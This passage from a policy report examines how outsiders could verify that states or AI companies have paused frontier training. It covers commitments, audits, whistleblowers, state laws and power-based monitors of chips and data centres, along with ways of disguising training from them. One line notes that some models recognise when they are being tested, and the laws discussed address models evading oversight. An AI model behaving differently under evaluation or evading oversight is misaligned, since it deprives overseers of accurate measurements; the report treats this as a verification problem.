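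People are harder to disguise than factories. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to leading AI development or advanced chipmaking, few enough for intelligence agencies to track many of them. Flyorov noticed that physicists had stopped publishing in journals, but many AI specialists already work for companies that publish little. Their move to a secret project would therefore be harder to detect from publications, though their former colleagues would still notice that they had gone.

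All these methods are for finding undeclared equipment. A state could also break a promise to pause by using known data centres, though *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that power meters can detect some disguised training.

### Whether a state can promise not to use its advantage

Even a rival that could see the whole programme would want to know what the government planned to do with it. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. It could keep that promise without ever pausing AI development.

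They find such a commitment hardest to make credible when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to exploit it. Costly gestures fail because an aggressive government would make them too (see the previous section). Penalties for breaking a promise fail if they no longer deter a country once it has the advantage. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to impose it.

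The alternative is to make aggression impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee either. Rivals would also have to be sure that the known systems had these limits and that no unknown systems existed. The second condition raises the same problem as the hidden cluster and the laboratory that Petrovsky's delegation did not get to see.

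One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept this today, and an aggressive America might take the chips back by force.

More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, telling Congress more about secret weapons, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. No single step would be enough, and some might backfire. For example, new reporting rules for AI weapons could lead a rival to suspect that such weapons were on the way.

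Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure whether America will gain a decisive advantage. In the earlier example, where domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks if the chance of domination is above 10%. A rival that is certain America will gain the advantage can tolerate at most a 10% chance that America would abuse it. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that America would get it if so. It can then tolerate a 40% chance of abuse, because 50% × 50% × 40% = 10%.

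If a programme is secret, rivals may doubt that it is close to success and so be less tempted to attack it. But they also can't confirm that it has stopped, so they may speed up their own programmes.

### How different states and companies are

States sometimes reveal their strength on purpose, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. But they choose what to reveal, and their claims can be false. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an aggressor. Civilian leaders in the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion, since they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. In the 1970s, according to Zilinskas, Soviet deception made senior American officials overestimate the importance of chemical weapons in Soviet plans. A rival can't test a state's claim the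 way a customer can test a released model, so the claim doesn't give a reliable lower bound on what the state can do.

Some states are also easier to observe than others. Most of the documents behind Nixon's decision are open to the public, while the Soviet ones remain classified. Elections, courts and a free press make it riskier for a democratic government to run a large programme that breaks its promises, even if only a few legislators know the details. The Soviet reaction to the American halt suggests that a determined sceptic may give these checks little weight.

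Companies vary just as widely in how much their silence reveals. The silent company in the earlier example was almost as hard to interpret as a state when it had outside funding. In this respect, Safe Superintelligence is therefore much closer to a ministry than to a company that depends on sales revenue.

Government contracts could let more companies fund themselves without public releases, because a company can sell secret work to an intelligence agency. So far these sales appear small. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which is about what Anthropic spent every day in the third quarter of 2026. If such contracts grew to cover most of a lab's costs, outsiders could no longer expect releases on the grounds that the lab needs revenue.

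Secret state programmes may depend on companies for chips, data centres and staff, and so leave commercial traces. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that rivals could probably see much of each other's AI development because leading models required thousands of advanced chips, but they warned that this might change.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between company and state as the law does. When DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. An analyst who thinks that way would expect the government to pay if sales stopped, so a company's need for customers would not reassure them.

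## How a company could prove that it has paused

Restraint here means choosing not to train models, whether or not existing ones stay on sale. None of the completed training halts of 2026 showed up in a release record, so a rival company would need other evidence that a company had paused. So would a foreign analyst who expects the American government to fund AI development even if sales stop.

### Anthropic's offer and the employees' letter

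In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic says the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if systems existed to check that developers had really stopped, and if the other leading developers stopped in a way that outsiders could verify.

Verification is a higher standard than detectability, which is only the chance that outsiders notice forbidden work. If a satellite has a 30% chance of spotting a secret data centre, cheating is somewhat risky, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no such centre exists.

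Anthropic considers even detection much harder for AI than for other weapons and technologies. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, the inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Inspectors who found a silo would know its purpose, but inspectors inside a company's data centre might not know whether the chips were training a model or answering customers.

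Anthropic pointed to the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that countries can build verification systems, but noted that such systems took decades to build. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was ahead.

Some critics doubted that the offer was sincere. Outlook Business quoted David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the company, which was preparing to sell shares, was promoting an option it didn't plan to take. The offer required nothing of Anthropic at the time, because neither condition held. Its later decision to delay pre-training without waiting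 for rivals is some evidence against Marcus's reading, though six weeks is a short delay.

Foreign governments had another reason for doubt. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that believed those reports would want more than the company's word that it had paused.

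On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. A week later, Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, reported more than 1,300 signatories. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

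OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By a rough count quoted there, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab. SpaceX's AI staff were conspicuously absent. The signatures don't verify that a company has paused, but a company that broke a promise to pause would have to hide the work from hundreds of employees who had publicly asked for the means to slow down.

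In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and three other state legislators who had sponsored such laws called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. In the one-page statement, they did not specify what the third parties would check.

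### Who could check a company's word

A company that sells to the public deals with many groups of people who see parts of its work, and each group could confirm something about a pause.

| Who could check | What they could confirm | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, through official filings | That executives had signed a specific statement; a large fall in research spending | A run that fits inside the normal research budget |
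| Auditors | That job records, chip allocation and staff accounts agree | Work that a dishonest company kept out of its records |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | How many chips the company has from them, and whether rented ones sit idle | What busy chips are computing; chips from elsewhere |
| Staff | Whether colleagues are training a new model | Projects that exclude them |
| Customers | That the models on sale have not improved | Every internal model |
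| Outside evaluators | What a particular model can do | Models that nobody shows them |

Financial accounts are too coarse to reveal most training runs. A $1 billion run would be less than 6% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026. A signed statement would be more useful, provided it was specific enough to be false, such as "We have trained no model above this size since 1 January" rather than "we are pacing our work."

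Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests modeling such statements on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies personally certify their financial reports every quarter, and false certification can be a crime. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. The method would cost little, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent cheater.

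Auditors could check a company's statements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving them access to training processes, chip allocation, internal records and staff. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit can also go out of date within days, so a report confirming a pause in March would be weak evidence of a pause in April.

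Scher notes that cloud suppliers already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and could perhaps adapt them to look for training. A supplier could also confirm that chips rented by a customer such as Anthropic were idle, which would be persuasive because the customer would still be paying for them. But suppliers want to keep large customers, and Google competes with companies that rent its computing power. Inspectors would therefore need the supplier's records as well as its assurances.

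Employees are probably the best source on a secret project, but only if enough of them know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that someone reports it within six months is 99.8%. If 20 know, it is only 45%. A company would also choose its most loyal staff for the project, which would lower the chance further.

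Payment and protection could raise those chances. An American programme for reporting financial wrongdoing gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count reporting schemes among the measures countries could use soonest, because they need no new technology.

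Customers and outside evaluators could notice if a company's models kept improving during a supposed pause. Scher lists tests for unexplained gains as one way to monitor an agreement. The results can only justify a closer look, because researchers can't reliably predict how good a model should be from what went into it, and some models now recognise when they are being tested.

### What the law requires about internal models

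California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. In March, New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

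The laws require companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the department can write and enforce further rules.

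The European Union's AI Act exempts research and development on a system before it goes on the market or into service. But it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use, so it is unclear when an internal research assistant stops counting as research. The accompanying code of practice requires companies to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, but they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market.

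Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules:

- **Unclear scope.** Neither American law defines "extensively", and European companies can set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.
- **Fixed checks on changing systems.** A company could assess an internal model in January and retrain it every day in February. If it judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to report any of them before the next quarterly summary.
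- **Missing information.** Regulators can't check the summaries against test data. New York's register will tell them who the developers are but not which internal models they have.

These gaps matter even more for a pause. The duties Kwon and Casper describe concern risks, incidents and releases, and do not require a company to tell anyone when it starts or stops training. A training pause might forbid the daily retraining in their example, but a company could do it between two truthful reports.

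Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. California's law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only ran training jobs might not be protected. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in the United States to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for audits as January 2028. The auditors will check whether companies comply with the law, which does not require anyone to pause, but a company could also ask them to check that it has paused.

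### Telling training from customer service

Inspectors could also examine what the chips are doing. A model only runs forwards, from prompt to reply, when it answers a customer. Each training step also runs backwards, to work out how the model's weights contributed to its errors, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this update especially easy to recognise because it depends on the speed of the memory and causes a brief, deep dip in power.

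Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software first checked whether the chip was doing AI work and then whether that work was training. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it.

They then disguised training as customer service in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. Software trained on the other disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates with a lot of ordinary service, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

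A company's chips also measure their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to identify training with 98% accuracy, but caught only 43% of the hardest disguised cases. Collecting the readings adds no overhead, but they pass through software that the company controls, so the company could replay old readings while the chips did something else.

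Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid guessing how a company might disguise training. The method works in three steps:

1. Inspectors record the chip's current while it does only permitted work, such as answering prompts or sitting idle.
2. They use separate recordings of permitted work to decide how unusual a reading has to be before it counts as suspicious.
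3. They monitor the chip continuously and raise an alarm if three out of five successive readings are suspicious.

The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer service, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, it was easy to corrupt. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used in the second step, the monitor missed all the training in one test where training and customer service shared the chip. The corrupted monitor gave no warning and still caught openly declared training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the chip while making their recordings.

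False alarms are another obstacle at large scale. The estimate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours is very rough, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, since a large training run uses many chips together. Nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster, or against a company that adapts its disguises to the monitor.

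A single power meter for the whole site would be cheaper. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a regular beat. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. Of eight ways to disguise a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step often hid the beat. The most effective version required 93% more computing power to train an equally good model, and the meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day.

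Silence would be informative here. The meter would raise a false alarm at an honest site on about one day in a thousand, so a day without an alarm is nearly eight times as likely with no training as with well-disguised training. A second quiet day would add little, because nearly all the runs that escaped detection on the first day would continue to escape it.

The meter also detects training only indirectly, through a regular pattern in power use. Some of the computing that serves customers produces a similar pattern, and a company could hide the pattern from training by using batteries to smooth its power use. If the pause allowed small training jobs, such as safety fixes, these would produce patterns of their own.

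### Why busy data centres provide cover

Measuring total energy use seems like a way around disguises, since all computing uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a company could hide even from a perfect meter. The energy needed for one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. Inspectors must therefore accept a range of readings as honest. A company could do its declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy it saved on hidden work:

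most hidden work = (declared work × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overheads include cooling and the power that idle chips use. A company that serves more customers has more declared work, so it can divert more energy without looking suspicious. But the hidden work also has to fit into the time when customers aren't using the chips. The next table shows both limits for an invented case where the range in the formula equals the lowest energy per hidden operation, overheads are known exactly and hidden work runs no faster than declared work.

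| Capacity used for customers | Limit set by energy | Limit set by free time | Most hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

In this example, a company could hide training most easily in a half-busy data centre. A closed one has plenty of unused computing time, but the company would have no legitimate reason to use much power there. A full one has no computing time left for training. Because customers' demand rises and falls, a company that serves them well will usually have some unused capacity.

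Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, energy readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a practical schedule that hid at least 41%. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9%.

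Over six months, 5.9% of the computing on 100,000 chips equals 5,900 chips running for 182 days, or about 1.07 million chip-days. Meta used about 0.88 million in 54 days of training Llama 3. The best energy check could therefore miss a run of that size, if the A100 results also hold for newer chips. In a six-week pause, it could miss only about a quarter of the six-month amount, so longer pauses need more precise checks.

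These limits assume that the declared work really took place. If a company exaggerated how much it was doing for customers, it could hide more undeclared work. Inspectors could check the company's figures against customers' bills and usage records. No such outside records exist for models used by the company's own staff, so the company could falsely cite heavy internal use to explain why its chips were busy.

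A full shutdown would be much easier to check. Customers would know immediately that the service had stopped, and the company would have to explain any large power use. But at its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic would lose about $34 billion over six months, and its customers would lose tools they rely on. A cheaper compromise would be to close the sites used for training and serve customers from others. Inspectors could then treat any substantial computing at the closed sites as a violation and focus their harder checks on the open ones.

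### Approved models and restricted research

Another approach is to let chips run only models on an approved list. During a pause, the list would contain the models that existed on the first day, so nobody would have to judge which ones were dangerous. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its weights. Training changes the weights, so a model trained further would no longer match its fingerprint.

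Inspectors would then need proof of which model each chip was running. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to get it. Security features inside the chips could record the chips' activity, or devices attached to the cables could copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors could also pick samples of the declared work, rerun them on chips they controlled and check that the results matched. If the sampled work was genuine and the declared total matched the site's capacity, little computing power would be left for training.

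These systems are mostly still designs. Baker and colleagues expect that companies could evade the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Scher points out that the nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. A company that fixed a fault in a model on sale would also need a new fingerprint approved, and a busy approval process might let other changes through.

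A company could obey a training pause and still make progress through research. Scher cites an estimate that around half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique can find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need a bigger cluster, which inspectors could watch.

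Countries that wanted to restrict research as well could require companies to register their plans in advance. An AI system could then read their code, experiment logs and documents and report only whether it had found forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also review the code for any large training run to see whether it used a new method. It would be hard to prove that every piece of work went through review and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. Resident inspectors could help, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

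| Check | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips' own readings | Tested on nine types of chip | The company controls the software |
| Outside sensor on each chip | Tested on one H200 | Untested on large clusters |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulated only | Batteries, permitted training and similar rhythms |
| Total energy use | Measured on A100s | Leaves room for large runs |
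| Approved models only | Mostly at the design stage | Proof of what each chip is running |
| Automated research review | Similar commercial tools exist | Proof that the review covers everything |
| Interviews, reporting channels and signed statements | Ready to use | Depends on who knows and whether they talk |

### The minimum evidence for a six-month training pause

No single check in the table would be enough. To confirm that a company had trained no new model for six months while its products stayed on sale, outsiders would need at least the following:

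1. **A public definition of the pause.** It should state which training is forbidden, above what size, with what exceptions and between which dates, and name who settles disputes. Without it, a company could continue and call the work a safety fix.
2. **A complete list of the company's chips.** Inspectors should compare it with the records of chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity providers. Otherwise the company could move training to a site that they weren't watching.
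3. **Fingerprints of every model, finished or not, on the first and last days.** If the company released a much better model three weeks after the pause, it should match one on the first list. If it didn't, the company would have to explain how it had trained and tested the model so quickly.
4. **Monitoring for the whole six months at every large site.** This means outside sensors, recordings of permitted work that the inspectors supervise, and repeated samples of declared work. A single visit each month would leave weeks in which to train.
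5. **Free access to staff and job records.** Inspectors should be able to interview people without warning, and every employee who might learn of secret training should have a safe way to report it.
6. **Regular reports from the inspectors, with immediate notice of any restart.** OpenAI's delay in announcing its October restart would be too long for a rival that had stopped in return.

A company could provide everything except the fourth item with existing methods, and OpenAI already has outside assessors on its premises who could begin the work. Rivals would then be more likely to detect a breach, but they could not verify the pause, because nobody has shown that the monitoring works in a large data centre that serves customers. Until someone does, the company could make its pause more convincing by switching off its main training sites and letting inspectors watch them stay idle. Even then,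 the inspectors could vouch only for the chips they knew about, and a company's hidden chips are as hard to find as a state's.
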